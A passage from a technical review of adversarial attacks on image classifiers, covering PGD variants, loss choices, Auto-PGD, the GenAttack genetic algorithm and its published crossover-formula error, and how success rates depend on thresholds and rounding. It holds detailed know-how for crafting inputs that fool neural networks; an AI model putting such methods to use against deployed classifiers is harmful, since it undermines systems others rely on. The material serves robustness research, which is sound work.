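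Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of more steps and restarts on an MNIST network they had trained on PGD images as a defence. The attacks were mostly untargeted, with ε = 0.3. Accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, and 91.8% under one run of 100 steps. Twenty runs reduced accuracy to 90.4% with 40 steps each and 89.3% with 100 steps each. The last attack used up to 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM, and caused more than twice as many errors.

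This is a little surprising, because they also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the budget. Restarts can still help because the losses differ slightly, and for an image near the decision boundary that can decide the label. An undefended network is much easier to attack, so restarts should matter less there, as Carlini and Wagner's 100% suggests.

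### Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their attack keeps a running total,

m_{k+1} = μ m_k + ∇L(x_k, t) / ‖∇L(x_k, t)‖₁

and steps in the direction that the signs of m_{k+1} indicate. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and μ = 0 gives BIM again. Dividing by the L1 norm stops a few steps with unusually large gradients from dominating the total.

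Momentum helped mainly when the attacker made the images on one network and tried them on another. In untargeted attacks on the ImageNet network Inception v3, BIM and the momentum version both succeeded on 100% of images. When Dong and colleagues showed the same images to Inception v4, the momentum version succeeded on 48.8% and BIM on 22.8%. BIM's images also transferred worse than those from single-step FGSM, which succeeded on 28.2%. These results give an attacker with white-box access to the target network little reason to add momentum. In the white-box attack on ResNet-152, another ImageNet network, the momentum version's success rate was 0.1 percentage points lower than BIM's.

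### Which loss to follow

Minimizing cross-entropy favors a high score for the target class, but the attack succeeds only if that score is higher than every other class's. The image with the highest target score is therefore not always classified as the target, and taking more steps doesn't fix this.

The four-pixel example has this problem at ε = 0.23. Raising pixels 1, 3 and 4 always lowers the cross-entropy, so they end at the edge of the budget. The only choice left is how far to lower pixel 2:

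| Change to pixel 2 | Source score | Target score | Third-class score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 35% | 37% | 28% | Target |
| −0.20 | 49% | 40% | 11% | Source |

The cross-entropy is lowest when pixel 2 falls by about 0.20. This lowers the third class's score so much that the target's score rises to 40%, but the source's score rises even more. An attack that minimises the cross-entropy perfectly therefore fails, although an adversarial image exists within the same budget. With α = 0.05, the iterated attack eventually moves pixel 2 back and forth between −0.18 and −0.23, the edge of the budget, and never reaches the target label.

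The logit margin corresponds directly to the success rule. For a target t it is

max_{j≠t} Z(x)_j − Z(x)_t

which is negative exactly when the target has the highest logit. Its gradient compares the target with the strongest other class and ignores the rest. In the example at ε = 0.23, an attack on the logit margin raises all four pixels for three steps, until the third class takes the lead. It then concentrates on that class, turns back to the source when the source leads again, and reaches the target at step eleven with pixel 2 at −0.05. The path is clumsier than the one cross-entropy took at ε = 0.3, but it ends in the right place.

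Carlini and Wagner compared several losses for targeted attacks on MNIST, using an attack that minimised the L2 size of the change together with the loss. With projection to keep the pixels valid, the attack reached every random target using either the logit margin or cross-entropy, but the mean L2 change was 3.41 with the logit margin and 4.11 with cross-entropy. When the margin was computed from scores instead of logits, the attack reached only 74% of random targets and 53% of the hardest. Cross-entropy did worse than the logit margin partly because it was hard to balance against the size of the change, a problem that fixed-budget attacks don't have. The score margin's failures are more relevant to iterated gradient-sign attacks, because saturated scores give poor gradients in any attack.

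Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). In an untargeted attack, where y is the correct label, the attacker maximises

(max_{j≠y} Z_j − Z_y) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, while it can make the cross-entropy's gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein showed how much this can matter on a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to turn an ineffective PGD attack into a much stronger one.

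The targeted version of this loss needs care. The attacker maximises

(Z_t − Z_y) / (Z_(1) − (Z_(3) + Z_(4))/2)

The numerator compares the target only with the correct class. That is enough for Croce and Hein's purpose, because an image with Z_t > Z_y is misclassified whichever class ranks first. A targeted attack can still fail, though, because a third class may rank above both. In the four-pixel example, raising any pixel increases Z_t − Z_y, so an attack that followed this difference alone would raise all four pixels at every step and end exactly where FGSM did. The denominator can change the path, but the formula doesn't require the target to have the highest logit. The logit margin is therefore safer when only the target label counts as success.

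No loss is best on every network. Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network had 94.0% accuracy against a 40-step attack on the logit margin and 93.2% against one on cross-entropy, so cross-entropy was slightly stronger. Croce and Hein ran untargeted attacks on 43 defended models. The best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the logit margin and 50.5% with DLR. Although the last two averages are almost equal, on individual models the logit margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

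### Auto-PGD: adapting the step size

A fixed step size can leave the attack stepping back and forth across the best point. If the four-pixel attack at ε = 0.3 continues after it succeeds, pixels 1, 3 and 4 stop at the edge of the budget, but pixel 2 alternates between −0.25 and −0.30 from step seven on. The loss is lowest at about −0.28, and steps of 0.05 keep overshooting it. This does no harm here because the target class already has the highest score, but on a harder image it could make the attack fail.

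Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to set the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move every pixel to an edge of the budget. Later steps also include momentum, combining 75% of the newly computed move with 25% of the previous one.

At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a while before it begins to refine. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

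- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found so far. Pixel 2's alternation would meet the first condition, because only every other step improves the loss.

Adapting the step size helped modestly. Across the same 43 models, Auto-PGD lowered the average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit margin and 48.5% with DLR. These figures are 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the best fixed setting, while changing the loss from cross-entropy to the logit margin lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. An attacker with limited time should probably change the loss first. Auto-PGD mostly lost to fixed-step PGD on models with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best.

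### How much the refinements add

Cinà and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 33 implementations of L∞ attacks on five CIFAR-10 models. An attack gets an optimality score of 100 if it always finds a perturbation as small as the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. The version of Auto-PGD in this table targets several classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| CIFAR-10 models | FGSM | BIM | Auto-PGD with several targets |
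|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 62.9 | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| Undefended model | 56.2 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Model with obfuscated gradients | 51.8 | 83.5 | 94.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from iteration itself. On the undefended model, BIM is within about a point of Auto-PGD, and the difference is substantial only on the model whose defence interferes with the gradients.

The benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, even when the attack aims at a particular class, so these scores don't measure targeted success. This distinction is especially important for FGSM, which found a misclassification for 99.8% of images on the undefended model when ε was unlimited. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, a single step reached a random target only about half the time.

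The choice of software can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On the undefended model, five libraries' versions of PGD, run with default settings, scored between 77.4 and 96.9. One library's Auto-PGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradients and had a 5.2% success rate, presumably from images the model already misclassified. It was among the best attacks when Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time. A low success rate for an iterated attack is therefore a reason to check the code before concluding that the classifier is robust.

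More recent work has concentrated on finding small perturbations efficiently. Scionis and colleagues built a version of Auto-PGD that changes ε during a single run, which avoids rerunning the attack at different fixed values. It lowers ε after a success, raises it after a failure and scales the step size to match. They combined this attack with others, including restarts and runs aimed at particular classes, and compared the combination with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks. With up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack in the L∞ norm on 10 of the 13 models held back for testing. Its largest gain in optimality was less than one point. Any wrong label again counted as a success.

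## Genetic-algorithm search: how GenAttack works

GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients, not even estimated ones like those *ZOO* uses. It keeps a population of candidate images and searches in rounds called generations. Each candidate has a fitness score, which measures how close it is to success.

### The algorithm, step by step

The attacker chooses the target t, the budget ε, the population size N, the mutation probability ρ and the mutation range α. The code that Alzantot and colleagues released then runs through these steps:

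1. Make N copies of the original image. In each copy, change each pixel value with probability ρ, by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Submit the candidates to the classifier and compute their fitness from the scores.
3. If the classifier gives any candidate the target label, return that candidate and stop.
4. Copy the fittest candidate, called the elite, unchanged into the next generation.
5. For each of the other N − 1 places, draw two parents at random, favouring the fitter candidates. The same candidate can be drawn twice.
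6. Crossover: build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other at random.
7. Mutation: with probability ρ, add a random amount between −αε and αε to each of the child's pixel values.
8. Clip every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range, then go back to step 2.

With ρ = 0.05, the first step changes about 39 of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit and about 154 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, far fewer than PGD's first step, which changes every pixel. Because the elite survives unchanged, the best fitness cannot fall from one generation to the next.

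The code clips the image it submits to the classifier but not the stored change to each pixel. With ε = 0.3, a pixel's stored change can drift to 0.45 while the pixel in the submitted image changes by only 0.3. A later mutation of −0.1 then has no effect on the submitted image, because the stored change is still above 0.3. Pixels therefore tend to stay at the limit once their stored change has drifted past it.

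### The fitness function

The code computes

fitness(x') = log F(x')_t − log Σ_{j≠t} F(x')_j

The scores add up to 1, so the sum over the other classes is 1 − F(x')_t, and the fitness is the logarithm of the target's odds. It is 0 when the target's score is 0.5 and rises whenever that score rises, so ranking candidates by fitness gives the same order as ranking them by the target's score, or by the cross-entropy loss that gradient-sign attacks usually follow. Alzantot and colleagues say they included the other classes to reward candidates for lowering those scores as well. This formula does so automatically, because the target's score can rise only if the total of the other scores falls.

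Taking logarithms helps the search distinguish between candidates with very low target scores. Suppose the classifier is confident, and two candidates give the target scores of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The scores differ by only about a millionth, but the fitness values differ by 4.6, which is enough for selection to favor the better candidate. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), an independent version of GenAttack, leaves out the logarithms and subtracts the other scores from the target's score directly. These two candidates would then have almost exactly the same chance of breeding, so the search would start with almost no guidance. The original code has a similar problem, but only for target scores far below 10⁻³⁰, because it adds 10⁻³⁰ to each score to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

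If a fitness function ranks candidates as cross-entropy does, the image with the highest target score may still not get the target label. The released code handles this by checking the label of every candidate, but the pseudocode in the paper checks only the fittest one. That was enough for the fitness in the first version of the paper, which subtracts the logarithm of the highest other score instead of the logarithm of the sum of the other scores. This earlier fitness is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the target has the highest score. An implementation that combines the pseudocode with the later fitness could miss a successful image already in the population.

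### How random changes add up

GenAttack's random changes can make progress even with 784 pixels to set. The linear calculation used earlier for FGSM gives a rough comparison. If each pixel of an MNIST digit changes the target's lead over the source at a rate of m or −m, a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.3 increases that lead by about 235m.

One mutation with ρ = 0.05 and α = 1 changes about 39 pixels by random amounts, and most of the effects cancel. A typical mutation gains or loses √(39 × 0.03) × m, or about 1.1m, where 0.03 is the variance of a uniform random number between −0.3 and 0.3. Half of all mutations help, so if the population is six and the five children are mutated copies of the elite, at least one child improves on the elite in 31 of 32 generations. The best child gains about 1.3m on average.

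At that rate, the search needs roughly 180 generations to match the gain from one gradient-sign step. A real search would need more to match it, because pixels reach the limit of the budget and later mutations undo some of the earlier ones. But it may reach the target with a smaller gain. The search works because selection discards bad mutations, so small gains accumulate instead of cancelling.

### One mating on the four-pixel classifier

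Crossover is supposed to speed this up by combining good changes from different candidates. The four-pixel classifier shows how it can, and also shows a mistake in the published formula. Take ε = 0.3 and two candidates, A and B:

| Candidate | Changes to pixels 1 to 4 | Source logit | Target logit | Third-class logit | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.25 | 1.80 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
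| B | −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 2.00 | −0.30 | 2.50 | −3.27 |
| Child with B's pixel 3 and A's other pixels | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.75 | 2.00 | −0.30 | 0.13 |

A is close to success, with a target score of 37%, while B's is under 4%. But B has a large increase in pixel 3, which A lacks. A child that takes pixel 3 from B and the rest from A gets the target label, although neither parent does. Of the 16 different children that crossover can produce from these parents, only this one succeeds without a mutation.

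Alzantot and colleagues write that a child takes each pixel from the first parent with probability

fitness(parent 1) / (fitness(parent 1) + fitness(parent 2))

For A this is −0.51 / (−0.51 − 3.27), or about 14%, so the much fitter parent supplies only about one pixel in seven. Of the children, 56% would be exact copies of B before mutation, and only 0.2% would be the successful child.

The formula goes wrong because both fitness values are negative. If the target class gets more than half of a candidate's score, the candidate has the target label and the attack stops, so no candidate that reaches the crossover step can have a positive fitness. Dividing one negative number by the sum of two gives a positive fraction that looks like a sensible probability, but the worse parent gets the larger fraction because its fitness is further from zero. The formula would work if the fitness values were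 positive. The fitness from the first version of the paper has the same problem, since A and B then score −0.45 and −2.80 and A's share is again 14%.

The released code doesn't use this formula. It first turns the fitness values into selection probabilities with a softmax,

p_i = exp(fitness_i / T) / Σ_j exp(fitness_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the search favours fitter candidates. The code draws parents with these probabilities, and then gives the first parent a share of p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) of the child's pixels. Exponentials are always positive, so the fitter parent always gets the larger share.

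| Crossover rule | A's share of the pixels |
|---|---|
| Formula in the paper | 14% |
| Released code, T = 1 | 94% |
| Released code, T = 0.3 | 99.99% |
| Released code, T = 0.1 | almost exactly 100% |

Huawei's version also bases crossover on selection probabilities, so two separate implementations avoid the error. With that version's fitness and default temperature of 0.3, A would supply about 90% of the pixels.

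However, the correction almost disables crossover in this example. At the released script's default temperature, T = 0.1, B has practically no chance of becoming a parent, and even if it did, the child would be a copy of A. The weaker parent supplies at least a quarter of the pixels only if the two fitness values are within about 0.11 of each other. This may happen often in a real population, where most candidates are recent descendants of the same elite. Crossover would then combine mutations from closely related candidates with similar fitness, which is useful but much more limited than the mixing of different solutions that the biological analogy suggests. Running GenAttack without crossover would be an easy way to measure its contribution.

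Mutation can still turn a copy of A into a successful image. If the copy gets a mutation of +0.25 on pixel 3, the stored change becomes 0.35, clipping reduces it to 0.3, and the result is the same successful image as before. Any increase above about 0.13 is enough. With ρ = 0.05 and α = 1, a little over 1% of A's copies get such an increase. The chance is small partly because the example has only four pixels, so most children don't mutate at all, whereas practically every child mutates on a real image.

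### Settings in the paper and in the code

Alzantot and colleagues report one set of parameters for both small datasets. The commands that Alzantot gives in the project's public repository are different:

| Setting | Paper, both datasets | Repository, MNIST | Repository, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size N | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mutation probability ρ | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Mutation range α | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
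| Selection temperature T | not listed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 100,000 queries | 10,000 generations | 10,000 generations |

The released code uses the same distortion budgets as the paper, 0.30 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. But 10,000 generations with a population of four come to only about 30,000 queries, and the MNIST command mutates six times as many pixels as the paper's setting while changing each by half as much. The paper describes 1,000 correctly classified images drawn at random, whereas the released script takes the first 1,000 test images and skips those that the classifier gets wrong, which leaves about 800 for a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy.

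The released code shows how the attack works, but it is not an exact record of the published experiment. The experiment is very unlikely to have used the inverted crossover formula, though the code can't prove this. Anyone reproducing the results should state which settings they used, and may get a different query count.

Reimplementations also need checking. Huawei's version keeps the first generation within ε of the original image, but keeps later generations only within the valid pixel range. Repeated mutations can therefore change a pixel by more than ε, and the attack can report success with an image that exceeds this limit. Measuring the L∞ distance between each returned image and the original would catch this.

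### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack and ZOO on 1,000 images per dataset, with one random target for each image. ZOO estimates the derivative for one pixel value at a time.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 100% | 996 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ZOO | 98% | 2,118,222 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |

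GenAttack succeeded slightly more often than ZOO and used 2,126 times fewer queries on MNIST and 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10. It needs about a thousand queries to reach a random target on these networks, which clearly makes it a practical black-box attack.

The 3.5% of CIFAR-10 attacks that failed probably did so because the search missed an adversarial image, not because none existed. In the same comparison, Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack reached every target at a similar average L∞ distortion. A genetic search's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of attacks that can succeed within the distortion budget.

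The median also excludes failed attacks. If each failed CIFAR-10 attack used its full 100,000 queries, these failures would add 3,500 to the average number of queries per attack, more than four times the reported median.

With a population of six, the CIFAR-10 median of 804 queries doesn't fit the released code's counting rule. The code counts N − 1 new queries per generation, because the elite is already scored, plus one for the first generation, so every count should be one more than a multiple of five. The median should follow the same rule, since 965 successes is an odd number and the median should therefore be a single attack's count. Both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 medians are multiples of six, which suggests that the experiment counted all six candidates every time, giving 166 generations on MNIST and 134 on CIFAR-10. Under the code's rule, these would take 831 and 671 queries. However,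 both medians are also multiples of four, the population size in the repository, so we can't tell from them which size the experiment used.

The figures for ZOO are much less certain. In *They Might Not Be Giants*, Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019) estimated that ZOO needs 384,000 queries on MNIST and 128,000 on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the iteration counts reported by ZOO's inventors by 128 gradient evaluations per iteration. According to Alzantot and colleagues, each evaluation takes two queries, so the totals should probably be 768,000 and 256,000. GenAttack would then need about 770 times fewer queries on MNIST and 320 times fewer on CIFAR-10. GenAttack needs far fewer queries than ZOO by any of these counts, but the factor of 2,568 is not a reliable measure of the difference.

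ZOO tries to keep the L2 size of the change small, while GenAttack accepts any change within its L∞ limit and stops at the first success. ZOO therefore uses some of its extra queries to make the perturbation smaller, a benefit that the comparison of query counts does not measure.

### Population size

A larger population explores more possibilities in each generation, but every extra candidate requires another query. A generation needs five new queries with six candidates and ten with eleven, so the larger population has to finish in half as many generations to use the same number of queries. Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images and found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total. They chose six as a compromise. Twenty images are enough to rule out very large populations, but not to show that six is better than four or eight.

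Mosli and colleagues measured the same trade-off for a particle swarm, another method that keeps a population of candidates. Their untargeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images allowed an L∞ change of 0.15:

| Candidates in the swarm | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 215 |
| 50 | 90% | 912 |
| 100 | 96% | 1,618 |

Here a small population used few queries but often failed. GenAttack's small population failed much less often, perhaps because Alzantot and colleagues let it run for up to 100,000 queries and mutation kept supplying new changes. The best population size therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make and on whether avoiding failure matters more than saving queries.

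### Scaling up to ImageNet

The basic GenAttack also reached all 100 random targets on Inception v3, the ImageNet network, at ε = 0.05, but the median number of queries rose to 97,493. Alzantot and colleagues then made two changes that cut the median to 11,081 without losing any successes.

The first change shrinks the search space. The attack evolves a coarse pattern of 96 by 96 pixels and stretches it smoothly over the whole picture, so each value affects several neighbouring pixels. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, this reduces the number of values to search from 268,203 to 27,648. The pattern cannot contain fine detail, but Inception v3 is evidently vulnerable to coarse patterns too.

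The second change reduces the mutations when progress stalls. Each time the best fitness fails to improve for 100 generations, the attack multiplies both ρ and α by 0.9. ρ starts at 0.5 and never falls below 0.1, while α starts at 0.4 and never falls below 0.15. Large mutations speed up the search at first, but later they mostly undo the elite's progress. The released code instead waits 300 generations while the elite is still far from the target, and it mutates every pixel in the first ten generations.

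The published comparison introduces both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each saved. The experiments on the two small datasets used neither change, and the basic version had little trouble there.

ImageNet also provides a better test of genetic search against gradient estimation. ZOO reached only 18% of the targets, with a median of 2.6 million queries, about 236 times as many as GenAttack. But two newer gradient-estimating attacks needed only 13,099 and 14,737 queries on the same network. The second used the same L∞ limit as GenAttack, 0.05, and GenAttack needed just 25% fewer queries. Most of the gap between GenAttack and ZOO therefore seems to come from ZOO's inefficient one-pixel-at-a-time estimates, not from a general superiority of genetic algorithms.

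### Other evolutionary attacks

Other researchers have kept GenAttack's overall structure but changed its parts, most commonly the fitness function. In GenAttack, fitness doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation as long as it stays within the budget.

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) includes perturbation size in the fitness, but only after the attack has succeeded. Until then, the fitness of a candidate in an untargeted attack is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score. Once a candidate fools the classifier, the attack subtracts a penalty for the size of its perturbation and keeps evolving to find smaller changes. It measures size with an S-shaped curve for each pixel, meant to match what people notice. On VGG19, an ImageNet network, this measure led to perturbations about a quarter smaller in the L2 norm than penalising the L2 norm itself.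 The success rate was 96% with either measure.

The selection formula in *POBA-GA* has the same fault as GenAttack's crossover formula. It divides each candidate's fitness by the total, which favours the worst candidates when every fitness is negative. If two unsuccessful candidates have fitness values of −0.9 and −0.1, the worse one has a 90% chance of selection. The worked example uses only positive values, from 0.45 to 0.95, so the problem doesn't appear. The fault probably does less damage than it might because Chen and colleagues pool parents and children after each generation and keep the fittest. Their mutation is more limited than GenAttack's. It multiplies the existing change to a pixel by a number between 0 and 2, so it can't reverse that change or alter a pixel that hasn't already been changed.

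Choosing parents by rank works even when fitness values are negative, because only their order matters. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, introduced QuEry Attack, which draws a few candidates at random and breeds from the best of them.

QuEry Attack also tries changes that are more likely to work. It starts with vertical stripes that move pixels by the full ε, and it mutates square patches instead of scattered pixels, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. Lapid and colleagues noticed that most of their adversarial images lay on the edges of the budget. A gradient-sign step goes directly to those edges, while GenAttack reaches them through a series of random changes of all sizes.

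With ε = 12/255 (about 0.047), QuEry Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on all 200 CIFAR-10 images with a median of 96 queries. On MNIST it needed a median of five queries at ε = 80/255 (about 0.31). These attacks were untargeted, so the counts can't be compared with GenAttack's 804 and 996. Lapid and colleagues' results for a rival particle swarm look unreliable. They are identical for three different CIFAR-10 networks, and on MNIST the swarm's success rate falls from 99% to 76% with a larger budget, which can only make the task easier.

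That swarm is AdversarialPSO, an attack by Mosli and colleagues. Each candidate moves through the space of images, partly towards the best point it has found and partly towards the best point any candidate has found. Unlike a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm has no parents or children. After a success, AdversarialPSO keeps halving the changes to individual pixels as long as the classifier still assigns the target label.

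Mosli and colleagues ran their targeted attack, AdversarialPSO, on the same network designs, trying all nine targets for each of 111 images per dataset. It succeeded for 72.6% of the targets on MNIST, with an average of 1,882 queries, and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 6,512. GenAttack had a clearly higher success rate, even though AdversarialPSO has no fixed budget and doubles its L∞ limit whenever it gets stuck. One likely reason is that AdversarialPSO's fitness function uses the target's score without a logarithm, which gives the swarm little guidance while that score is close to zero. The limit of 300 iterations may also have cut some attacks short.

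Other methods depart further from GenAttack. The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones, and *GenGradAttack* combines a genetic algorithm with gradient-based optimisation. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) evolve a single perturbation to make a network misclassify as many images as possible. After 64 generations, adding the perturbation to ImageNet images lowered accuracy from 76% to 31% for a ResNet-50 and from 81% to 58% for a vision transformer, a network without the usual convolutional design.

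Wang and colleagues' algorithm does not automatically carry the best candidate, or elite, into the next generation, a step GenAttack relies on. Their penalty for large perturbations becomes stricter in every generation, so a candidate that scored best under the old penalty may score poorly under the new one, and they reassess every solution. GenAttack can keep its elite because its perturbation budget and fitness function stay the same throughout the search.

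## What counts as a success: labels, confidence thresholds and averages

GenAttack reports a 96.5% success rate on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as successful as soon as the target class has the highest score. Other researchers also require that score to pass a threshold, which can lower the success rate on the same images. Published rates also cover different images and targets, and many averages leave out failed attacks.

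### Rules for a single attack

Under the simplest rule, an attack succeeds if the classifier's top label is the target. Carlini and Wagner use this rule however large the change to the image is, while Alzantot and colleagues also require the change to stay within ε. The classifier needs little confidence in the target, because with ten classes a score just above 0.1 can be enough to make it the top label.

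A stricter rule sets a confidence threshold. Chitic's University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls an image "good enough" if the target is the top label and "τ-strong" if the target's score is also at least τ. Chitic ran an evolutionary attack on 100 images for each of ten ImageNet networks. It reached the target label in 96.8% of the 1,000 runs and a target score of at least 0.75 in 92.8%. The two rates differed by one percentage point on VGG16 and ten on DenseNet201. Some good-enough images had much lower scores. When the attack altered a llama image to be classified as an agama, a kind of lizard, "agama" was the top label on four of the networks with scores between 0.11 and 0.24.

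A confidence threshold can also make success impossible on an image where an attack can reach the target label. In the four-pixel example at ε = 0.3, the iterated attack reaches the target label with a score of 45%. If it continues, the score peaks at about 61%, the highest that any perturbation within the budget can achieve. With a threshold of 90%, every attack would fail on this image.

Carlini and Wagner control confidence with a logit margin instead. Their loss stops rewarding a larger margin once the target's logit is κ above every other logit, and a success rule can require the same margin. They used κ = 0 for their main results, which is equivalent to the top-label rule, and raised κ to make images that would also fool a second network. When they tested transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of images that transferred rose steadily with κ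 and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that share required κ = 40.

A margin of κ does not correspond to a single score, because the score also depends on how many other classes are close behind. For ten classes, the softmax formula gives these limits:

| Target's lead in logits | Target's score if all nine rivals tie | Target's score if only one rival matters |
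|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

A score threshold of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a margin between 2.2 and 4.4. At larger margins, scores soon become too close to 1 to be useful, while margins of 20 and 40 are still easy to tell apart.

Both rules depend on the scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, so a lead of 5 is large on the first network and trivial on the second. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes the top label, so the top-label rule is safer for comparing different classifiers.

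Some defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. An attack that checks every candidate and stops at the first hit can therefore succeed by chance. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of getting the target label on any one query. After 100 candidates, the attack has a 99.4% chance of at least one hit, but the image it returns will usually fail on the next query. If success requires the target label on three queries in a row, the chance of a false success falls to about 1%. This stricter rule also rejects some fairly reliable images, since an image that gets the target label on 90% of queries has only a 73% chance of passing.

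### Rounding to 256 levels

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attacks work with continuous values. Carlini and Wagner round their images and count a success only if the rounded image still gets the target label. If it doesn't, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed. They note that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1 but does matter for their own attacks, which make much smaller changes.

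*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) compares success rates before and after rounding for many attack tools and concludes that the problem is "far more serious than originally thought". Users of some tools could reduce the losses by changing the settings, but this made the attacks slower or the changes more visible. Ten tools offered no way to avoid or reduce the losses. These findings don't contradict Carlini and Wagner's results, because they checked and repaired their images after rounding.

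Rounding should matter more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If it moves each value by a random amount of up to half a level, the rounding error has an L2 norm of about 0.06 on a CIFAR-10 image, or 19% of the average change in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on random targets. On MNIST it is about 0.03, or 2%. The error points in a roughly random direction, so it affects the classification much less than a deliberate change of the same size, but it can push an image back over a nearby decision boundary.

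A gradient-sign attack needs no rounding if it starts at the original image and its step size and budget are whole numbers of levels, because every pixel then lands on a valid level. GenAttack adds random fractions of a level, and its CIFAR-10 budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels. If a pixel at the edge of that budget is rounded to the nearest level, it ends up 13 levels from the original, slightly over the limit. An experimenter should therefore round towards the original image and query the classifier again before counting a success.

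### Where each attack stops

A confidence threshold applied after the attacks finish affects them differently. GenAttack returns the first image that gets the target label, so the image is usually close to the decision boundary and its target score is often modest. FGSM with a fixed ε takes the full step whatever the score, so its image may fall short of the target class, land well inside it or pass through it into another class.

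An iterated attack may stop once the label changes or continue past that point, depending on the code. The untargeted version of BIM in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) stops at the first wrong label. Chitic's BIM takes a fixed number of steps and keeps raising the target's score after the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest successful ε also tends to produce images near the decision boundary, so many of their gradient-sign successes would probably fall below a confidence threshold of 0.9.

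The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can reverse a ranking. Each entry is the target's final score on one of five image-target pairs. The target is the top label in every case except the one with a score of 0.12.

| Pair (invented data) | Genetic search, stops at the target label | Iterated attack, takes all its steps | Genetic search, continues to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
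| 2 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.74, out of queries |
| Success by top label | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Success at 0.9 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

If success means making the target the top label, the genetic search succeeds five times and the gradient-sign attack four. If the target must also reach a confidence of 0.9, the gradient-sign attack succeeds four times and the genetic search never does, but only because the genetic search was allowed to stop before reaching 0.9. The two attacks tie when the genetic search's stopping rule includes the threshold.

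In Chitic's comparison, BIM does better under the top-label rule, but the evolutionary attack does better under a 0.999 confidence threshold. BIM took five steps with ε = 8/255 and reached the target label in all 1,000 runs, but only 549 of its images had a target score of at least 0.999. The evolutionary attack, which used 0.999 as its stopping condition, reached that score in 716 runs.

These figures don't show that the evolutionary attack is stronger. It had a population of 40 and up to 103,000 generations, which allows about 4.1 million queries, while BIM used five gradients and was not set to run until it reached 0.999 confidence. Chitic says the experiment was not meant to compare performance. A fair comparison would set the threshold before the attacks run and use it as the stopping condition for both.

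### The Luxembourg thresholds

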